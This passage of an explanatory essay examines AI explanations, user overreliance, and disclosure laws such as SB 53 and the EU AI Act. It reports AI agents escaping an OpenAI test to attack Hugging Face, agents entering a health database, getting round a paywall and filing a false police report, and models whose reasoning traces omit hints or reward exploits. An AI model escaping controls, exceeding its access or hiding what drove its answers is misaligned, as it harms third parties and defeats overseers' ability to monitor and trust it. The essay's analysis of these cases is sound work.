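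Both groups agreed with the AI about equally often overall, so the rationales seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many. Evaluators may especially welcome a written reason to say no because it gives them a ready justification for the safer choice. A loan officer could react the same way to a fluent paragraph about an applicant's debts. But the panel's opinion is an imperfect standard, since nobody knows which of the rejected ideas would have succeeded.

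*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 participants made loan decisions with advice from an AI. They read eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, and decided whether the applicant was creditworthy. They then saw the AI's advice and could change their decision. Some could consult a dashboard that showed, for example, which facts had influenced the AI most, or the smallest change to the application that would have reversed its advice. Others could ask for the same information in a conversation, and in one version a language model answered their questions.

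People who received explanations through a conversation understood the system somewhat better, and trusted it more, than those who used a dashboard. But people overrelied on the AI with both formats, most of all when a language model generated the conversation. The explanations came from standard methods that analyse the loan model itself, so overreliance isn't limited to justifications that a second model writes afterwards. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people who have explored a system's explanations believe they understand it better than they do.

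### When checking is cheap

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the most promising defence of explanations in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they stand to gain, rather than accepting wrong answers simply out of gullibility. Checking many explanations takes as much effort as doing the original task.

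In five experiments, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Solving a large maze takes a long time, but if the AI highlights its proposed route, anyone can quickly see whether the line runs through a wall. On difficult mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's answer. On easy mazes the explanation made little difference, because people could check the answer without it. Explanations that were harder to read helped much less. People also relied on the AI less blindly when more money was at stake.

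The same reasoning applies to the bank. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, a careful check always reveals the mistake, and each mistake that gets through gives the officer an hour of extra work later. Checking then saves her an average of six minutes per application (60 × 0.1). If a check takes twenty minutes, she is better off accepting every recommendation. But if the screen says "decline: monthly debts exceed 45% of income" and shows both figures with links to the bank statements, she can check in one minute, so checking is worthwhile. An explanation such as "the applicant's profile resembles those of past defaulters" contains no specific figures for her to check.

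The calculation also shows a weakness in relying on explanations, because the officer weighs only the consequences she faces herself. The bank seldom discovers its mistaken rejections, so they affect her little or not at all, and even a one-minute check may not be worth her time. A better explanation can't fix this, but a bank could by regularly reviewing a sample of its rejections.

The rejected applicant has a much stronger reason to check than the officer does, and she knows her own finances better. The experiments described here test people deciding whether to follow an AI's advice, so they provide little evidence about explanations that help someone contest a decision about herself. The case for explanations is probably stronger for that use.

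Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who study how people work with AI, also argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the answer, and that few explanations do. The mole experiment fits this view. A lay person can confirm that a mole is slightly asymmetrical, but that doesn't tell her whether it is cancer.

### Can better design reduce overreliance?

If ordinary explanations mostly persuade people to accept an answer, designers could try adding something that helps them doubt it, such as links to its sources. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a language model's explanations on general knowledge questions. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Visible inconsistencies in the explanation also reduced reliance on wrong answers, which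 is a good reason not to remove them.

Sources make an answer easier to check, provided people open and read them. Sources are most useful for facts that somebody has written down, such as the maximum dose of a painkiller. A patient who asks whether the mole in her photograph is dangerous can't check the answer in any document.

Some evidence beyond the small experiment by Palod and colleagues supports presenting both sides. In a 2024 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, 80 people checked factual claims using either a search engine or a language model's explanations. People who read the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they relied too much on the model when it was wrong. Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but it did not make them significantly more accurate than people who used the search engine.

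Two-sided arguments may also make people doubt good answers. In the experiment with exam problems, people accepted fewer right answers after reading both sides (68%) than after reading a one-sided argument (74%), though this difference could also be due to chance. A model told to argue against a correct answer must produce objections, and a non-expert may find them convincing. Jessica Bo and colleagues found a related problem when they compared several ways of discouraging reliance on language models. According to Palod and colleagues, the methods reduced overreliance but didn't make people's reliance more appropriate overall.

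Telling people how confident a system is seems to help less than one might expect. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to the system's reliability but didn't improve their decisions. If a system is 70% confident in each of ten answers, about three will be wrong, and the scores don't show which three. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu nevertheless wants medical chatbots to tell users plainly when they shouldn't rely on an answer. Such a warning could prompt users to see a doctor, even if it doesn't improve their own diagnosis.

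Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues recommend this because more participants became deferential when the AI's diagnosis came first, but the evidence is weaker than their recommendation implies. Among doctors who read written explanations, the deferential share was 19 points higher when the diagnosis came first, which suggests that even experts are more easily led before they have formed their own view. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 points and could have been due to chance. The order made no clear difference to either group's final accuracy. Participants in the loan experiment by He and colleagues also decided before seeing the AI's advice, and they still overrelied on it.

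Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) provide better evidence for designs that make people stop and think. They compared ordinary explanations with three designs in which people had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations alone. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them. The designs also worked better for people who enjoy demanding mental tasks, so they would do less for a tired loan officer or a worried patient.

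## Has published information led to consequences for those responsible?

After researchers published a damaging audit of face-analysis software, the companies they named improved their products. A New York City law that relied on employers to publish audits of their hiring software produced very few. Broader laws covering AI developers became enforceable in California and the European Union in 2026. Officials have since demanded information from developers, and California has sued OpenAI, but nobody seems to have paid a fine under either law as of early December.

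For each case it helps to ask what somebody published, who read it, what those readers could do about it and what changed afterwards.

### Naming companies with high error rates

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and grouped them by sex and skin tone. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's product misjudged 34.7% of them, compared with 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent each company its results, then published them with the companies' names.

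Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each product misjudged darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

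All three companies in the first audit had released new versions by then, and their products improved most for the group that the audit had highlighted. Amazon had not been publicly named in that audit, and its product performed about as badly as IBM's originally had.

This is good evidence that the publicity worked, though it relies on only two comparison companies, Amazon and Kairos. Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for either, so they couldn't tell whether those companies' products had been improving too. A company can also tune its software to do well on a test it knows researchers will repeat.

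The audit had several advantages that a system card usually lacks. It produced one alarming number that any newspaper reader could understand, and customers could switch to a rival with a better number. The companies could fix the problem without giving up a profitable product. The researchers also didn't depend on what the companies chose to disclose, because they only needed to send photographs to each product and count the wrong answers.

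But the companies faced consequences only in a loose sense. They got bad publicity and had to do some engineering, but nobody made them answer to the people their products had misclassified. Some critics of face analysis also didn't want it to become more accurate, because they objected to the surveillance it makes possible. The audit gave these critics evidence for their campaign, but no say in whether companies sold the software.

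### New York City's hiring law

New York City tried to make such audits routine. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers that use certain software to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software in advance.

The main figure in the summary is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women to the interview stage, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although a rejected candidate might cite the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

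For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues worked with 155 student investigators to check how many employers complied. They searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit that the students could find.

The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law. It applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer can decide that its recruiters have the final say, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and publish nothing, without having to explain its reasoning to anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or doesn't use such software.

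In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement agency. The agency could have made its own inquiries, but it mostly waited for complaints about hiring software and received only two in the first two years. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, and operators misdirected three quarters of them.

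Waiting for complaints makes little sense here, because a candidate who gets a rejection email doesn't know what software the employer used. If the employer also failed to send a notice, she has no reason to suspect a violation. The penalties are also small, at most $1,500 per violation, although each day counts as a separate violation. An employer with a bad impact ratio may well worry more about a discrimination lawsuit than about the fine for hiding it.

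Unlike *Gender Shades*, the law made disclosure compulsory, but it let employers decide whether they had to disclose. In *Gender Shades*, the researchers chose which companies to test.

### What does SB 53 require?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of the most capable models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

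A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework and their results. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether the developer is complying. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the state's attorney general enforces the penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

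The law sets no minimum level of safety for models. According to a California Assembly analysis, the law also prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, and only requires developers to state "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which preceded the law, recommended this approach, known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* argues that AI changes so quickly that premature rules could lock in bad policies, and that disclosures will supply the evidence for better ones.

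The state has less power to verify than some legislators wanted. A mid-2025 draft of the bill would have required yearly third-party audits of developers, according to another California Assembly analysis. The legislature later removed the audits, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, so in practice much of the checking falls to outsiders who compare what a company promised with what it published.

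The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises to "rate every model from one to three before release" takes on a legal risk, because its compliance is easy to check. A competitor can avoid that risk by promising only to "assess risks as appropriate", a commitment that is nearly impossible to break.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety promises, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It first did so in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that under OpenAI's own rules, the Preparedness Framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims.

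OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the rule in its safety report on the model. OpenAI may well have always meant the rule this way, but a company that can clarify a rule in the same document that reports on its compliance will rarely conclude that it broke the rule. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

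In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's rules. In it, OpenAI says it will assess each new model in four categories: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. It assigns the model a *risk tier* from one to three in each category, and each tier requires particular safeguards.

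The second accusation concerned those tiers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI had released three models since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. None of their system cards gave a tier in any category. The Midas Project counted at least three violations during the year. Tyler Johnston, its founder, said companies are free to choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you have to follow through".

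OpenAI told the magazine it was "confident" it was complying. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had rated its models under the Preparedness Framework, and gave Astra the highest rating, "critical", for cybersecurity. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no rating for loss of control.

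The published documents leave at least three possibilities open:

- OpenAI assigned the tiers but didn't publish them. It would then have followed its framework, but may have failed to publish the results of its assessments as the law requires.
- It never assigned them. It would then have broken a promise that the law makes binding.
- It considers its Preparedness ratings equivalent to the tiers. A court would have to decide whether the framework allows this, and the argument is weakest for loss of control, where there is no rating to substitute.

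The Midas Project has a strong case that OpenAI didn't publish what its framework led readers to expect. Readers may not have missed much information about the models' behaviour, since the Astra card has a long section on alignment tests and monitoring, but they did miss the tier rating. Unlike a discussion of misbehaviour, the rating would have committed OpenAI to specific safeguards, and readers could have checked whether those were in place.

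The dispute shows that documentation can attract critical readers. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit, compared two public documents, noticed an omission and got a national magazine to report it. But it couldn't demand OpenAI's internal records or collect the penalty itself. By early December, OpenAI seems to have faced no penalty over the missing tiers.

A penalty might have had little financial effect on OpenAI. If the state won the maximum for three violations, OpenAI would owe $3 million, which a company with revenue of $30 billion a year takes in about every 53 minutes. Bad publicity, a court order or the loss of a cautious customer could easily cost OpenAI more.

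### Why did the law miss the July attack?

SB 53 also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. In July 2026, as described earlier, hundreds of AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Yet it looked like the kind of event the law was meant to cover.

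The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model, or theft of its weights, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the July attack. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually occurred, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One could argue that the attack fits this last category, but the agency evidently didn't read it that way.

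A broader bill, SB 1047, would have required reports when a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of serious harm, even if no one was injured. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes Newsom should have signed the earlier one, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

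Software fails constantly, and a narrow definition could keep trivial reports from overwhelming an agency with few AI specialists. But reports of near misses are often the most useful. Aviation authorities investigate near-collisions between aircraft so that they can learn from them before there is a crash. The July attack was more than a near miss for Hugging Face, because the agents entered its systems.

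The public found out about the intrusion anyway. Hugging Face had detected and stopped it by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, KQED reported. OpenAI then published an account and later let in the outside investigators whose findings appear earlier. This was a success for voluntary transparency, and OpenAI deserves some credit. But Hugging Face's security staff already knew that something had happened. When agents misbehave only inside a company's own network, there is no outside victim to notice.

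In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* likewise says the state needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York shortened the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, and Illinois added the independent audits that California had dropped. The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline, because the deadline doesn't apply to anything outside the definition.

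### From disclosures to lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, acted on the attack, mostly with older legal tools. His office opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI around the end of September, as announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office sued on 16 November.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Those two laws are not specific to AI. Unfair competition law covers misleading statements by any business, and governments have used nuisance law in cases over lead paint and opioids.

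Much of the case rests on what OpenAI told the public. The complaint alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but removed safeguards during tests and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that these assurances misled customers and the public, and that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

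If the allegations hold up, OpenAI's published description of its test environment as secure will have given a court a statement to compare with the facts, a benefit that few people mention when they praise documentation. A company can't easily mislead anyone about its test environment if it has said nothing about it. The lawsuit doesn't depend on whether ordinary customers read the statements closely or understood how such a test environment works.

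According to the complaint, OpenAI also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure it hadn't volunteered to the public. Bonta's lawyers say they got little else, and describe the response to their subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

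OpenAI's objection to being singled out has some merit. It published an account of its own failure, and the lawsuit may lead other companies to disclose less about theirs. As with audits, the remedy would be to require incident reports from every company. But the objection holds only to the extent that OpenAI was candid, which is one of the points the plaintiffs dispute.

Four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a SpaceX company. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on news reports in its opening pages. It describes agents that gained access to an Australian government health database, got round a paywall on vote-count data and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Journalists had based their reports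 on what companies and victims disclosed. The nonprofits may find it hard to take the case further, because private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they themselves lost money or property.

Neither lawsuit had produced a judgment by early December. Bonta is asking for penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The order could matter more than the penalties because it would address the conduct that led to the attack, whereas SB 53 mainly requires companies to describe their conduct truthfully.

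### Do employees fill the gaps?

Employees often know about an incident long before outsiders do. Unlike outside readers, they can also tell whether a published framework describes what the company really does. SB 53 therefore bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers or violations of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reporting.

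The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and sees agents leaving their test environment may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traces this limit to late amendments.

"Illusion" is probably too strong, because California already had a general law against punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, and it still applies. But much of what matters in AI safety isn't illegal. The July attack didn't have to be reported, so an employee outside the safety team who wanted to tell the state about it would have found it harder to show that the law protected her.

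### What can the EU demand?

Developers have to publish only one of the EU AI Act documents described above, the summary of their training data. The European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used, and say whether they also used licensed material, users' data or text generated by other models. For data collected from the web, they list the domains that supplied the most content, normally the top 10%. They explain how they respected copyright holders who had opted out, and how they removed illegal material.

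A newspaper publisher could use this list to find out that a developer had copied its website, and then ask for payment or sue. The publisher knows what to look for, understands what it finds and has a lawyer, so most of what it needs to turn published information into consequences is in place. Someone who writes a small blog is much less likely to find it among the top 10%, and can't tell from its absence whether the developer copied it.

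Other parts of the summary are too coarse to be very useful. Developers report the amount of text in one of three bands, and the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so one model in it may have learned from 10,000 times as much text as another. The summary also doesn't show whether the data included a published safety test. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

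The documentation duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, it would be €900 million, several hundred times the $1 million that California can demand for a violation of SB 53. Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing to answer a request for information can lead to a fine by itself.

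The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer at a firm that represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. He describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, and thinks the requests show that it now expects developers to have their documents ready.

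The Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These could matter a great deal, because a small company can't make a developer explain why it withheld information. The medicines chatbot company from the earlier example could report such a refusal to the Office, which could then ask the developer for its reasons.

It is too early to say whether this will change how developers behave. The Office has questioned developers, while New York City's agency did not question most employers. The developers' answers aren't public, and the Office doesn't seem to have announced a fine as of early December.

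### Should disclosures go to the public or to a regulator?

California and the EU both publish some information and send the rest to officials in confidence.

| Information | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California) | Everyone | The framework, apart from redactions |
| Risk assessments for a new model (California) | Everyone | Summaries and results |
| Risks from a developer's own use of its models (California) | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
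| Critical safety incidents (California) | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymous yearly summary |
| Training data summary (EU) | Everyone | The summary |
| Technical documentation (EU) | AI Office, on request | Nothing |

The third row covers some of the most sensitive information. Developers use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, often with fewer safeguards. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that they normally have to send the state summaries of the resulting risks every three months. If OpenAI told the state before July that its agents might escape from a test, the public wouldn't know.

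There are good reasons for this secrecy. A detailed account of how agents escaped could help someone attack the same weakness elsewhere, and a developer may tell an official things it would not tell its competitors. The state's yearly report must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, according to the law's text as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Officials can also ask the developer follow-up questions, which someone reading a system card cannot do.

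The drawback is that the public can't check the officials' work. New York City's agency found one problem where the state's auditors found 17, and residents learned this only because the auditors had the power to look. California's refusal to confirm or deny an investigation is normal for a prosecutor, but it meant the Midas Project couldn't tell whether officials were examining its first accusation or had ignored it. Officials may also lack the staff to read what they receive, or may hope to work for the companies later.

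The OpenAI cases suggest that public and confidential disclosure can expose different problems. The Midas Project could spot the missing tiers only because OpenAI's framework and its system cards were both public. If they had been confidential, only officials could have noticed, and they might not have. But reading the published documents would not have revealed the 80 losses of control. OpenAI gave that number to an office that could issue subpoenas, and the public learned it because the office decided to sue.

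Non-experts depend heavily on that decision. Someone whose health records were in a database that an agent entered can't read OpenAI's logs and may never hear of the incident. A confidential report helps her only if officials fix the problem or warn her. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but they would first have to know that one had happened inside a company.

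Starting in 2027, California's emergency office is due to publish yearly summaries of incident reports. They will be anonymous, so readers won't learn which developer had which incident. They will presumably leave out the attack on Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of 2026, because the office decided that it didn't meet the threshold.

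## When does disclosure leave people more confident than they should be?

A summary of AI incidents that leaves out the best-known one can make a year seem quieter than it was, even if every line is true. Disclosure can also mislead people when the discloser behaves worse afterwards, when an explanation is wrong about the system it describes, or when a company writes to please whoever is scoring it. Experiments support the first three of these four mechanisms, but the evidence for the last is mostly indirect.

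### When silence looks like average news

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that bad news comes out even when no law requires disclosure, because readers assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Suppose every developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly. A developer can publish its true score or say nothing, but it can't lie. If everyone stayed silent, readers would rate each developer at 50, the average. Every developer above 50 would then gain by publishing. Readers would realise that the rest scored between 0 and 50 and rate them at 25, so the developers above 25 would gain by publishing too. This continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain.

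The argument breaks down if some readers don't make this inference. Let *s* be the share of readers who take silence to mean 50, while the others correctly work out the average score of the silent developers. If developers below some score *t* stay silent, that average is *t*/2. A developer that scores exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so:

*t* = 50*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*/2, which gives *t* = 100*s* / (1 + *s*)

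| Readers who take silence to mean 50 | Developers who stay silent | Their true average | How far those readers overrate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Those below 9 | 5 | 45 points |
| 50% | Those below 33 | 17 | 33 points |
| 100% | Those below 50 | 25 | 25 points |

As more readers become suspicious of silence, fewer developers benefit from staying silent. But the readers who still trust silent developers then overestimate them by more, because only the worst developers stay silent. These trusting readers are likely to include non-experts.

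Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument with a simple game in which one player had private information and could choose whether to show it to another. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to react, and their predictions were accurate on average. Many of the receiving players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they repeatedly learned what the informed players had withheld.

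A bank's purchasing staff might get that kind of feedback over several years and several suppliers, but a loan applicant or a patient almost never does. Readers of a system card probably have a harder task than the players, who knew exactly what the other side could have shown them. Few readers could name the tests that a developer might have run but not reported.

Silence isn't always bad news, though. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites research which found that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings didn't display them, while those with fairly good ratings did, to stand out from worse competitors. The paper itself is about companies that don't know what their audience wants. An AI developer, for example, might not know whether readers would see a large collection of news articles in its training data as a sign of quality or as theft.

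Disclosure also takes staff time and creates legal risk. If that burden were equivalent to losing 10 points, developers scoring below 20 would stay silent even if every reader reasoned perfectly (*t* − 10 = *t*/2). So a reader who assumes the worst about every missing score will also make mistakes, although smaller ones.

The simplest remedy is to make gaps visible. A VoxEU article concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". The Foundation Model Transparency Index makes gaps visible to specialists by giving no point for a missing fact, and a standard form could do the same for everyone else. If a chatbot's card said "drug interactions: not tested", a clinic manager wouldn't have to notice that the information was missing. The form would also need a "does not apply" option, to avoid the ambiguity of New York City's missing audits.

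### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even a prominent and truthful disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) ran an experiment in which 147 students either estimated the value of the coins in six jars or advised the estimators. Estimators saw each jar from about a metre away for ten seconds and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote a suggestion for an estimator.

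Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one version of the experiment, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion disclosed this conflict of interest to the estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict of interest, hidden | Conflict of interest, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
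| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Advisers suggested about $3 more than they privately believed when their conflict was hidden, and about $7 more when the note disclosed it. The advice rose by about $4, but the estimators discounted it by only about $2.50 more after reading the note, and even that change could have been due to chance.

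Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is *moral licensing*, in which an adviser who has warned the estimator may feel that exaggerating is now acceptable. The other is *strategic exaggeration*, in which the adviser expects the estimator to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate.

When the conflict was disclosed, individual guesses were further off, even though the average guess in the table was almost exactly right, because guesses that were too high cancelled out guesses that were too low. Estimators also earned $1.25 a round instead of $1.59, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The task was flawed, however, because people tended to underestimate the jars. Inflated advice was therefore sometimes closer to the truth, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away.

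The researchers dealt with this flaw in a second experiment with 261 participants, in which estimators guessed the sale prices of real houses. Estimators had much more information this time and kept the same adviser for four rounds, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Estimators now discounted the conflicted advice significantly, which tended to help them, but disclosure affected both sides' earnings much as it had in the first experiment. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examined both explanations for the exaggeration, and *Keeping a Clean Reputation* also reports harmful effects of disclosure.

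Other experiments suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harm in real life, according to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020). Cain and Banker reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most doctors with conflicts of interest sincerely believe their own advice, so a warning doesn't make them seem less sincere. Cain is defending his own earlier finding, but the reply seems right about AI developers too, since the people who write a system card mostly believe in the model.

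Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with AI developers, and not all the research on human advisers will carry over. Sunita Sah and colleagues found in 2013 that disclosing a conflict of interest can increase the pressure people feel to follow advice even as they trust it less. This pressure may come from the awkwardness of doubting an adviser face to face, and few people worry about offending a chatbot. Moral licensing also concerns an individual's conscience, while a committee and a legal department may decide what a company publishes. Strategic exaggeration doesn't depend on anyone's conscience, so it is more likely than moral licensing in a company.

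The findings apply most directly to paid evaluators. When an auditor discloses a payment from the developer, readers learn something useful, but the experiment suggests that they will adjust for it too little and that the auditor may feel freer to be lenient. Estimators did best when their adviser had no conflict of interest. A group that takes no money from the company it examines, like METR in the Hugging Face investigation, therefore protects readers better than one that takes money and discloses it. Where the conflict can't be removed, a second opinion or a penalty for exaggeration would at least give the adviser a reason not to exaggerate.

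### When the explanation isn't the reason

An explanation can mislead people even if its developer means well. It is natural to read a model's reasoning trace as a record of what produced the answer. Researchers often check whether it is by planting a hint:

1. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask again and add a hint that points to a wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor thinks it is C.
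3. If the model switches to C, they look for any mention of the hint in the reasoning trace.

In 2025, Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test whether models' reasoning traces mention the hints that change their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The traces that left the hint out were longer on average, so a user can't assume that a detailed trace is complete. In another part of Anthropic's study, models learned during training to exploit hints for reward but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

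Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the traces mentioned them in 69.7% of these. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned them least often (39.7%) and a newer DeepSeek model most often (89.9%). Larger models weren't consistently better. Models mentioned a hint in 79.4% of cases when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answer key, but in only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before.

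These percentages depend heavily on the method. For DeepSeek-R1, Young got 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's 39%, and a second way of grading the same traces gave 94.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed between the studies, and the graders applied different standards for what counts as a mention. A developer could therefore report that its model's reasoning was 39% or 95% faithful without making up data. Under all three measurements, though, traces sometimes omitted what changed the answer.

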